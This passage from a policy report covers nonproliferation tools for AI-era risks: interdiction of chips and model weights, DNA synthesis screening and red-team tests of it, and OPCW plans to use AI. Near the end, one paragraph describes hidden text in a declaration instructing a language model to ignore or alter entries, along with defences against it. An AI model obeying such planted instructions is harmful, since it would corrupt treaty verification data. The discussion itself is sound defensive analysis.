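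Few cases would be so clear, because the same chips can train a weather model or run a shopping website. A weapons laboratory can also rent computing power from a data centre without receiving any hardware. Even when chips do pass through a port, the port state may have no legal grounds to seize them if it has not adopted chip controls like the American ones.

North Korea is an exception because Security Council Resolution 2397 of 2017 bans exports to it of industrial machinery in two customs categories that include computers and integrated circuits. PSI members pledged in 2018 to support the resolution, so they need no new agreement to intercept chips bound for North Korea.

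For other destinations, members would have to agree on what evidence ties computing hardware to a weapons programme, and many would have to extend their customs laws to goods in transit. The agreement should be narrow. Intelligence that a named weapons institute had ordered the chips would be reasonable grounds for interception, but general worry about a rival's computing power would not. If the PSI were used to enforce American chip policy, members that trade heavily with China would probably stop cooperating, perhaps on ordinary weapons cargo too.

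### Model weights sent over a network

The PSI does not work for model weights sent over the internet. Its first principle covers the "transfer or transport" of related materials, which might just include an upload, but all the specific actions that follow concern cargo, ships, aircraft and ports. Customs officers could seize a hard drive of weights from a shipping container, and the 2005 protocol's reference to software might apply if prosecutors could prove that the model would significantly help to make a weapon and that the sender intended this. But a competent smuggler would have little reason to ship a drive when they could send the weights online.

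The first difficulty is how quickly a model can be transferred. A model with 40 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 80 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can move in about eleven minutes. The two hours that a flag state has to refuse a boarding would be far too long. Copying is a worse difficulty, because deleting a file from one server does not remove copies elsewhere, whereas unloading the centrifuge parts in Taranto kept them from reaching Libya.

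A digital counterpart to the PSI would therefore be most useful against things that stay in one place for a while, such as a web page offering stolen weights or a cloud account on which a weapons group is running a model. It would need at least the following:

- **Notice to hosting and cloud companies.** Governments would need a contact at each large company who could respond at any hour. They could send the file's digital fingerprint so that the company could find identical copies, although retraining the model even slightly would change the fingerprint. Countries in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already keep round-the-clock contact points for help with electronic evidence, and could use them to pass requests across borders.
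- **Legal grounds for removal.** A hosting company can often remove a file under its own terms of service, much as the owner of the *BBC China* agreed to change course. If it refuses, the government needs a law that makes hosting the file illegal. Stolen weights are the easiest case. A biology model that a university published lawfully is the hardest, because many researchers may depend on it.
- **Speed, with a check afterwards.** The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives hosting companies one hour to comply with a removal order. Officials can recognise a propaganda video far more quickly than they can judge a model's potential for misuse, so a similar rule for weights should begin with a temporary suspension. A court could then review it within days, and the government could compensate the company if the suspicion was wrong.

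Cross-border cases would also need something like the boarding agreements. The country hosting the server could agree in advance that a company may suspend access at a partner country's request unless the host government objects within minutes. Few governments would give foreign officials that power over general-purpose models. They might accept it for stolen weights, because the developer would usually be asking for the suspension too.

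### Members' statements and China's objections

PSI members have acknowledged the problem but have not yet set out a procedure for it. At a meeting on the South Korean island of Jeju in May 2023, they committed to considering the challenges posed by AI, 3D printing and quantum computing. In their joint statement, published by the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023), they were firmer about intangible technology transfers, which they said the PSI needed to address. They also promised an action plan. The published text lists 66 states, well short of the full membership. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) had counted 58 when the meeting closed.

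Later events have mostly involved training. The tabletop exercise at Pacific Shield 25 built on the Jeju statement. In June 2026, more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo, where experts briefed them on how emerging technologies might apply to WMD, according to the National Defense University's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026).

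China has never endorsed the PSI. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reported that China's senior arms control official, Zhang Yan, cited doubts about the legality of interdictions. A year earlier, China's objections had led the Security Council to remove the word "interdict" from the draft of Resolution 1540. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia are also missing from the 2024 list of members, although Russia belonged to the expert group in 2013.

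Other critics call the PSI an American-led club that stretches the law of the sea. Dunne replies that its principles explicitly limit members to lawful action, and that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan praised it in 2005. The reply is convincing about the written principles but less so about how members apply them, because outsiders cannot check operations that governments keep secret. The United States has also never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, and American military officials said this failure made recruiting new members harder.

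These objections would be stronger against a digital version. States have long argued over innocent passage, but they share a treaty on it. No comparable agreement covers when one country may have a file removed from another's servers. If an American-led group asked cloud companies to take down a Chinese open-weight model, China would probably see this as an attack on a competitor, and the file could still be available on Chinese servers.

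Cooperation on individual cases may be more realistic. States outside the PSI regularly work with members on specific shipments, and the United States has approached China directly about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace. A request about one stolen model or one named buyer would not require China to endorse the PSI.

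## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can rarely stop a digital file from crossing a border, but a virus designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes its genetic material. Most laboratories order the DNA sequences they want online from a company and receive the DNA by post. CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* describes this service, DNA synthesis, as building DNA from scratch with chemicals or enzymes. The company can check each order before making the DNA.

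Screening works whether the customer's design came from a leading chatbot, a small model on a private computer or no AI model at all. A developer's safeguards protect only its own model, and users can often remove them from an open-weight one. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that an order reveals both what someone wants and who they are.

Concern about orders for synthetic DNA predates modern AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In 2006, the *Guardian* newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer.

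### How a supplier checks an order

Practice varies between companies, but a careful supplier goes through roughly five steps:

1. Software compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It usually compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether the institution is real and whether the stated purpose makes sense.
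3. If the software flags the order, a trained reviewer decides whether the match matters. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a listed virus, and its biosafety officer can confirm this.
4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it.
5. It reports any concern it cannot resolve to the authorities, and keeps records that investigators can use later.

*Beyond sequence similarity* describes the first step of screening as a "rule-out" test, meant to establish that an order is safe. In practice, the software clears an order if its closest match is not a known sequence of concern, so it can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database.

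Suppliers also use different databases and different definitions of a sequence of concern. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of several screening tools on the same test sequences. When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the rest, because it defined a sequence of concern differently or used another method. A customer refused by one company might therefore be able to get the same sequence from another.

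### Testing the software on AI-redesigned proteins

AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its shape, and possibly its function, stays much the same. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and partners, including four DNA synthesis companies, tested whether screening software would still recognise such proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they used open-source AI software to produce more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran the matching DNA sequences through the suppliers' screening tools. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

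Some of the tools could not reliably detect the variants. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands escaped detection. After their makers updated them, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had rated more likely to work. The abstract of the study's preprint, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives no average detection rate for the original software, so the size of the improvement is less clear than the final result.

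The 97% figure covers only some of the variants, and the computer measures could be wrong about which ones would work. Follow-up laboratory work by a team that included the study's lead author, Bruce Wittmann, is mildly reassuring. The team made redesigned versions of harmless proteins, and its results suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein so much that the updated software misses it while keeping the protein functional.

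The researchers reported the flaw to the people who could fix it long before they made it public. Their first technical report dates from October 2023, and the updates were in use by the time the paper appeared two years later. Software companies often handle security flaws this way. The researchers also withheld sensitive data and code, which could have helped someone design sequences that escape detection. Other scientists can apply for access through IBBIS, the Geneva foundation for screening standards.

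Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, then tested the updated tools on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces of 25 to 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Two of the four tools worked well down to about 50 nucleotides. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

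These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole, so the test provides little evidence about the variants that had escaped. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use the tools. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

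Developers of design tools could also help suppliers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could examine marked sequences more closely. But someone with bad intentions would probably choose a tool that adds no mark, so suppliers could not assume that an unmarked sequence is safe.

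### False alarms and the reviewers' workload

In any search for something very rare, even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The tool that flagged too many harmless pieces of DNA is an example.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose suppliers receive one million orders a year, of which ten are dangerous, and their software flags nine of the ten. A reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flagged order and works 1,700 hours a year.

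| | 1% of harmless orders flagged | 0.1% of harmless orders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Dangerous orders flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that a flagged order is dangerous | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 110 |
| Review time | About 5,000 hours | About 500 hours |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 3 | About 0.3 |

Three salaries would be a small cost for a whole industry, but keeping the reviewers alert would be harder. At the higher error rate, each would check more than 3,300 flagged orders a year, about three of them dangerous, and could easily fall into the habit of approving everything. A supplier could reduce false alarms by making its software less sensitive, but it might then miss more than one dangerous order in ten.

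Customer checks ease this trade-off because a reviewer can quickly clear a routine order from a well-known vaccine laboratory and spend longer on one from a new company with no website. These checks will matter more as suppliers screen shorter sequences, since a short stretch of DNA is less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism.

### Who sets the rules

Suppliers wrote the first common screening rules themselves, in the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). American companies lead the group, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke are also members.

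The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers suppliers a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism. IBBIS is based in Switzerland partly so that suppliers do not associate the tool with any one government. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated standard to cover screening. Both the tool and the standard are voluntary unless a law, funder or customer requires them.

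The United States has gone furthest towards compulsory screening. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy known as NSTM-6, replacing a 2024 framework that had relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone receiving federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to:

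- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and screening tools. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

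The European Union had no law on purchases of synthetic DNA as of June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. An advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

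| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | In use | Members, by their own promise |
| ISO 20688-2 | Published in 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| US policy NSTM-6 | Issued; full effect in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers in the EU market |
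| UK screening guidance | Published in 2024 | Nobody; voluntary |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification | Suppliers, if it passes |

China and India have large markets but no national screening policy, as Mehta and Hopkins note.

The share of the market these rules cover depends on whether one counts suppliers or synthesis capacity. Zakaria and colleagues cite IBBIS data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates the share of DNA that is screened, because most of the largest companies screen and some others may do so without disclosing it. The IGSC long estimated that its members held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that figure is old and self-reported.

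The United States accounts for roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. NSTM-6 directly covers only those made with federal life sciences funding, although a supplier that has to screen some customers' orders may find it simpler to screen all of them. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that rules for the entire US market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell there.

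Requiring all suppliers to screen orders would take a law. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, have bipartisan support, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in an open letter published by GEN (2026). The suppliers' support is partly self-interested, because screening costs money and competitors that skip it can charge less. Large companies can also absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

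### Weak points

The most obvious gap is that some suppliers do not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues describe interviews in 15 African countries, where researchers said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, mainly because few of those countries have clear rules. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that even in the United States, about a quarter of research on human pathogens receives no federal money and so falls outside a rule based on federal funding.

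IGSC membership does not guarantee good screening either. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. This result is more worrying than that of the AI study, because the virus was well known and the customer did not exist. It suggests that better customer checks would help at least as much as better software.

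The test also exposed the problem of split orders, in which no single supplier sees everything a customer is buying. Competing suppliers are reluctant to share customer data. Under NSTM-6, verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could then notice a pattern across suppliers. The authorities would still not see orders placed with foreign companies outside the scheme.

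Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so there may be no order for a supplier to check. NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, but it does not cover machines already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this concern, and adds that manufacturers are free to decide whether to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and screening cannot detect that work.

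Money may be a more immediate problem. NIST has a year to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences, verify the tools and test the suppliers, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University said in the same report that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. If NIST falls behind, suppliers could have a certificate that nobody has properly tested.

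### Linking screening to the treaties

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026), a legal study, argues that the BWC and Resolution 1540 cover synthetic DNA and oblige states to control it. It also argues that states should meet this obligation by requiring suppliers to screen orders. The argument about coverage is convincing because the BWC's ban extends to the components of biological agents, and the Australia Group's lists, which help define "related materials" under Resolution 1540, already include genetic material from certain pathogens.

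Resolution 1540's controls may miss an AI-designed sequence that is on no list, but the BWC still obliges states to stop anyone from making it as a weapon. Neither text mentions screening, and a government could plausibly say that it meets its duties through criminal law, laboratory licences and export controls. It is therefore harder to argue that states have a specific legal duty to require screening than that they must have some kind of control.

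States could strengthen screening without amending the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) or Security Council Resolution 1540. A BWC review conference could record an agreement that preventive measures under Article IV include screening by DNA suppliers, as the 2011 conference did for its understanding of which agents the ban covers. The 1540 Committee could record in its matrix whether each country requires suppliers to check orders and customers, and could refer to the ISO standard in a technical guide. Both steps need consensus, but few states have any reason to oppose basic checks on this commercial service.

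Developing countries might object that screening raises the price of DNA and gives rich countries another way to refuse them technology, contrary to the BWC's promise of peaceful exchange. Free screening tools weaken the cost argument, though reviewers still need training and pay. Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom work for IBBIS and another provider of screening tools, warn against requiring advanced checks for AI-designed sequences from the start, because smaller suppliers might then give up on screening. They would begin with basic sequence comparison, simple identity checks and a named person who handles suspicious orders. That seems the right minimum for an international rule, since even these checks would be new to many suppliers.

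## Updating chemical weapons inspections and monitoring

A DNA supplier can check a customer's design before making it, but toxic chemicals have no comparable checkpoint because chemists can make many of them from ingredients that numerous companies sell for ordinary purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), governments report what their industries make and trade, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check those reports. This system works best for listed chemicals, but AI can propose unlisted ones.

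### How the OPCW checks compliance

The treaty's three schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and close relatives with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk, including phosgene. The OPCW also monitors plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making dangerous ones.

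Governments declare the relevant plants and trade every year, and inspectors visit some of the sites to check the declarations. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making unscheduled chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026, but Fernando Arias, then its Director-General, warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might make that impossible.

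Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In the treaty's first 28 years, no state made such a request, probably because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

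When inspectors' samples need outside analysis, the OPCW sends them to designated laboratories. These are national laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests.

The OPCW also investigates alleged attacks, but its powers depend on where they happened. In Syria, it has a mandate to identify the perpetrators. Its investigators reported in January 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had carried out a 2016 chemical attack in Kafr Zeita that injured 35 people. In Ukraine, it can only assist at the government's request. Its experts have made three visits and confirmed the riot control agent CS in battlefield samples. Arias told the Council that the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, had no authority to act on its own initiative on the allegations from Sudan's civil war. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating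 alleged attacks.

### Banned but missing from the lists

In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any schedule. Arias replied that using it to harm people would still make it a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory. But a laboratory that makes a small amount of epibatidine for research does not have to declare it under the schedules, and an inspector on a routine visit would have no particular reason to look for it.

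Members can add chemicals to the schedules, but this takes time. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, they agreed in November 2019 to add four entries to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. The OPCW working group notes that public information on these substances is still scarce, which makes it harder to choose detectors and protective equipment.

AI could greatly increase the number of unlisted candidates. In a 2022 paper published as a warning, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment that turned a drug-discovery model towards toxicity. They worked for an American drug company, King's College London and a Swiss government laboratory.

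Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules. A prediction that a molecule is toxic does not show whether anyone could produce it, store it or use it as a weapon. Since 2022, however, tools that plan chemical synthesis have become more widely available, and the working group concluded that these tools reduce the time and expertise needed for planning.

The OPCW could use similar tools for defence. Detectors usually identify a substance by comparing its spectrum, a distinctive pattern of measurements, with a library of known spectra. A new molecule has no entry in the library. AI models can predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, so a laboratory could also search the predicted spectra for a match.

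Models can also estimate toxicity. The OPCW working group cites a system that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while the animal tests themselves gave the same result 81% of the time when repeated. The first figure measures accuracy and the second measures repeatability, so they do not show that the software is better than a laboratory. Predictions are also likely to be least reliable for the new agents that most concern the OPCW, because these molecules are unlike anything in the training data.

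The group proposes mapping the chemicals around known warfare agents. A good map would help inspectors find gaps in the schedules, but anyone who stole it could use it as a list of weapons to try. The OPCW already faces sophisticated cyberattacks, so it should probably keep the map on an isolated computer and give member states only conclusions, such as which class of ingredient deserves more attention.

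### Sixteen recommendations

The working group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. During its one-year mandate, which ran through 2025, it met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai. The members heard 26 presentations, agreed on all 16 recommendations by consensus, and published their report in March 2026.

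| Area | No. | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | Keep assessing developments in AI |
| | 2 | Follow automated laboratories closely and run practical exercises with them |
| Outreach | 3 | Strengthen ties with other bodies, including those working on AI safety and ethics |
| | 4 | Keep a list of vendors of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and warn them about misuse |
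| | 5 | Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals |
| | 6 | Draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI |
| Verification | 7 | Build an AI system to help process declarations |
| | 8 | Look for other uses of AI in verification, such as spotting anomalies |
| | 9 | Test or develop AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals |
| Staff and training | 10 | Hire data scientists and software engineers |
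| | 11 | Train inspectors with AI-supported virtual and augmented reality |
| | 12 | Simulate chemical plants and incidents for training |
| | 13 | Build a secure chatbot for staff |
| | 14 | Map chemicals related to known warfare agents, and possible routes to them |
| Help for member states | 15 | Set up a training programme on AI, including how to recognise misuse |
| | 16 | Pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are developing them |

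Most of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI or its knowledge of the field. Only a few, mainly 4, 5, 6 and 15, could directly help prevent the misuse of commercial tools. This is understandable because the OPCW controls its own databases but has no authority over software companies.

### Signs of misuse and the list of vendors

The OPCW working group suggests four possible signs of misuse:

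- someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason
- a user sends unusual patterns of queries to a synthesis-planning service
- a user makes sensitive queries through an anonymous connection
- someone rapidly develops new chemical ingredients or intermediates

Police or customs officers might notice the first sign, but usually only the software company could see the queries. Because the OPCW intends the list for national authorities, it would be of limited use in countries where companies have no duty to report suspicious users.

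The signs would also produce many false alarms. Pharmaceutical chemists routinely design new intermediates, and some hide their identity online to keep a project from competitors. The group proposes workshops with national experts to develop the list. Those experts could test draft signs on companies' records of ordinary research projects, with the companies' permission, and discard any sign that flags too many projects. They should also keep the detailed list confidential, since anyone planning an attack could use it to avoid attention.

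The list of vendors would record what each tool can do, how people get access to it and what safeguards it has. It would cover online services, software that companies install themselves, open-source tools and programs built into automated laboratories. OPCW staff could then approach the vendors whose tools posed the greatest risk. The group discusses measures such as checking users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

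Vendors could ignore the OPCW's advice, but a few might welcome it, because a small software company may never have heard of the CWC and would not want to be linked to a poisoning. The list of tools should be confidential because it would highlight those that anyone can use without being checked. Publishing it in full would help attackers choose which ones to try.

### Laboratories that work by remote control

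In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the operator's robots carry out the experiment. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment based on the results of the last one. The OPCW working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Self-driving laboratories are still mostly advanced research projects, though companies are beginning to sell standard parts for them.

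Cloud laboratories could weaken a traditional method of detecting weapons work, watching who buys ingredients and equipment. The laboratory's operator buys everything, so the customer may not appear in chemical sales records. An automated laboratory could also supply some of the practical skill a customer lacks. The trial with biology novices suggested that lacking this skill remains a serious barrier even for people with AI advice.

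The operator of a cloud laboratory can see every instruction and refuse to carry it out. This makes the laboratory easier to supervise than a private workshop, provided that the operator checks its customers and screens their experiments. Screening experiments would be harder than screening DNA orders, because a harmful result may depend on several reactions that each look ordinary. A customer could also split the reactions between operators.

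The CWC's inspection system would rarely reach these laboratories because they usually handle far less than the 200-tonne threshold for unscheduled chemicals. Lowering that threshold enough to include them would also bring in many university laboratories. National licensing that requires operators to verify customers and keep records would be more practical.

The group itself makes the more modest recommendation that the OPCW talk to developers, carry out regular technical assessments and run exercises based on real uses. An exercise could reveal a lot if an operator let OPCW chemists submit a suspicious but harmless series of orders to see whether its staff noticed.

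### One declaration, step by step

About 90 countries submit declarations to the OPCW, in six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and the documents range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff have to type in the data from those documents. The OPCW working group proposes an AI system modelled on one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is developing for nuclear reports.

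Suppose a government sends a 300-page printed declaration in Spanish. One line states that a company exported 12.5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical. The line would pass through six steps:

1. **Scanning.** Software converts the page into text, and the system keeps an image of the original. A faint decimal point could turn 12.5 into 125.
2. **Translation.** Software translates the text into English, and a reviewer who knows both languages checks it. Chemical names are a particular problem because one compound can have several.
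3. **Extraction.** Software copies the chemical, quantity and trading partner into a database. It might record the export as an import. It must also leave the government's own mistakes alone, since a silent correction would change an official declaration.
4. **Approval.** An expert compares the database entry with the original, edits it if necessary and approves it.
5. **Storage.** The system records who checked and changed each entry. Staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words, though a search may still miss something relevant.
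6. **Comparison.** Software checks the export against the importing country's declaration. If that country reported 12.5 tonnes and the database says 125, the system flags a discrepancy. An official then decides whether to recheck the scan, question the two governments or take no action.

The expert's approval in step 4 is the most important safeguard and probably the most fragile, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct entries may stop looking closely. The IAEA's system uses confidence scores to flag doubtful readings, but software can also give a wrong reading a high score.

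For example, if a declaration has 2,000 entries and the software reads 99.5% of them correctly, ten are wrong. If eight of the ten have low confidence scores and the expert checks only low-scoring entries, two errors reach the database. Checking a random sample of the high-scoring entries would show how often they are wrong.

The group recommends first testing the AI system on a small number of declarations under close supervision, and setting an error rate that would trigger a wider review. The trial should also count the mistakes staff make when they type in the data themselves, to show whether the AI system, even if imperfect, is an improvement.

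Someone could also interfere deliberately by hiding text in a document that instructs a language model to ignore or alter an entry. The group would run the system on computers with no outside connection, which protects confidential data from leaking but does not stop an instruction inside a declaration. Filtering the incoming text would help, as would the expert's comparison with the original page.

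Better processing of declarations would reveal contradictions between them, but not a stockpile that a government had left out. Since 2014, the OPCW has identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. Resolving the rest depends on access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence. In January 2026, inspectors went to a Syrian base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had taken them away a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard.

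AI may still be useful in the Syrian investigation. That same month, Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents, which its experts have scanned and are analysing. Software that translates and searches documents could help the experts find names, places and deliveries to follow up. In its account, the OPCW does not mention using AI for this work.

### Pairing countries

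The proposal to pair countries builds on an OPCW programme, run in various forms since 2002, in which an experienced laboratory helps another improve its chemical analysis. For AI, a country with advanced skills would offer training, technical help and perhaps access to software, data and computing power. The less experienced country would explain what it needs and what its circumstances allow. The OPCW working group would give priority to managing data properly and recognising misuse, since many countries could not afford the full programme.

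Laboratory partnerships have a clear goal, which is for the assisted laboratory to pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. AI partnerships have no equivalent yet. A sensible first goal would be for the assisted country to submit its declarations in a standard digital format, which would also reduce the OPCW's workload. Partners should be more careful about sharing models that predict toxicity or plan synthesis, because these could help a weapons programme.

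### Meetings before and after the report

The OPCW began to give AI sustained attention in 2024. It consulted ten outside experts that April, and in July it opened the AI Research Challenge, a competition for ways to use AI in its work. The European Union and the United Kingdom paid for the competition, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*. The OPCW chose four projects on identifying chemicals and on forensics, the analysis of evidence from suspected attacks. The projects were unfinished in September 2025, and the working group's March 2026 report describes their findings as still to come.

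In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC. The 190 participants, from 46 member states, discussed the risks of AI and the need to give all regions access to its benefits.

China co-hosted a training workshop in Shanghai in June 2025. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 participants from 28 countries. They discussed misuse by terrorists, but much of the programme concerned research, industrial safety and China's approach to AI governance. They also watched a demonstration of an online tool that plans how to synthesise known and unknown compounds. The OPCW intends to repeat the training every year, mainly for developing countries.

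All CWC members meet each November at the Conference of the States Parties. The 2025 session had an agenda item on emerging technologies. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) emphasises that AI can support verification and create risks, while India's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) puts more weight on peaceful uses and wider access to technology. *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) calls for proactive measures against AI-driven threats.

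When Arias presented the working group's report to the Executive Council in March 2026, it still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board and then endorsement by the Director-General. The board's next session was scheduled for 5–8 May, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

Members still give much of their attention to older weapons. *中方敦促日本尽快销毁在华遗弃化学武器* (邵, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a meeting that China held at the 2026 Conference, which ran from 23 to 27 November, to press Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. More than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended the meeting, including the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior. Japan had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January.

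### What advice can change

The recommendations are not binding. If the Director-General endorses them, the Secretariat can act on some of them, such as testing the declaration system or contacting software vendors, without a treaty change. Member states would have to fund larger projects, and only they can pass laws on cloud laboratories or suspicious queries.

Members had approved the OPCW's budget for 2026 and 2027 by December 2025, three months before the working group published its report. Until 2028, the OPCW would therefore probably have to pay for new data scientists from existing budgets or voluntary contributions. It had already drawn €3 million from its reserves in 2025 because members paid late, and Syria remains its most demanding task.

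With so little spare money, the declaration system seems the best place to start. The OPCW already has the data, and the time saved could eventually offset some of the cost. Virtual reality training can wait. The list of vendors is also cheap, and a few chemists could begin it without new software. The list would do more good if the vendors' home governments agreed in advance to follow up when a company ignored a warning.

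## Strengthening the biological weapons ban and investigating suspected attacks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is supported by a four-person office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which prepares meetings, collects governments' reports and helps countries that ask. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, has an organisation with inspectors, laboratories and a budget. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the BWC still lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

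### Why the BWC has no inspectors

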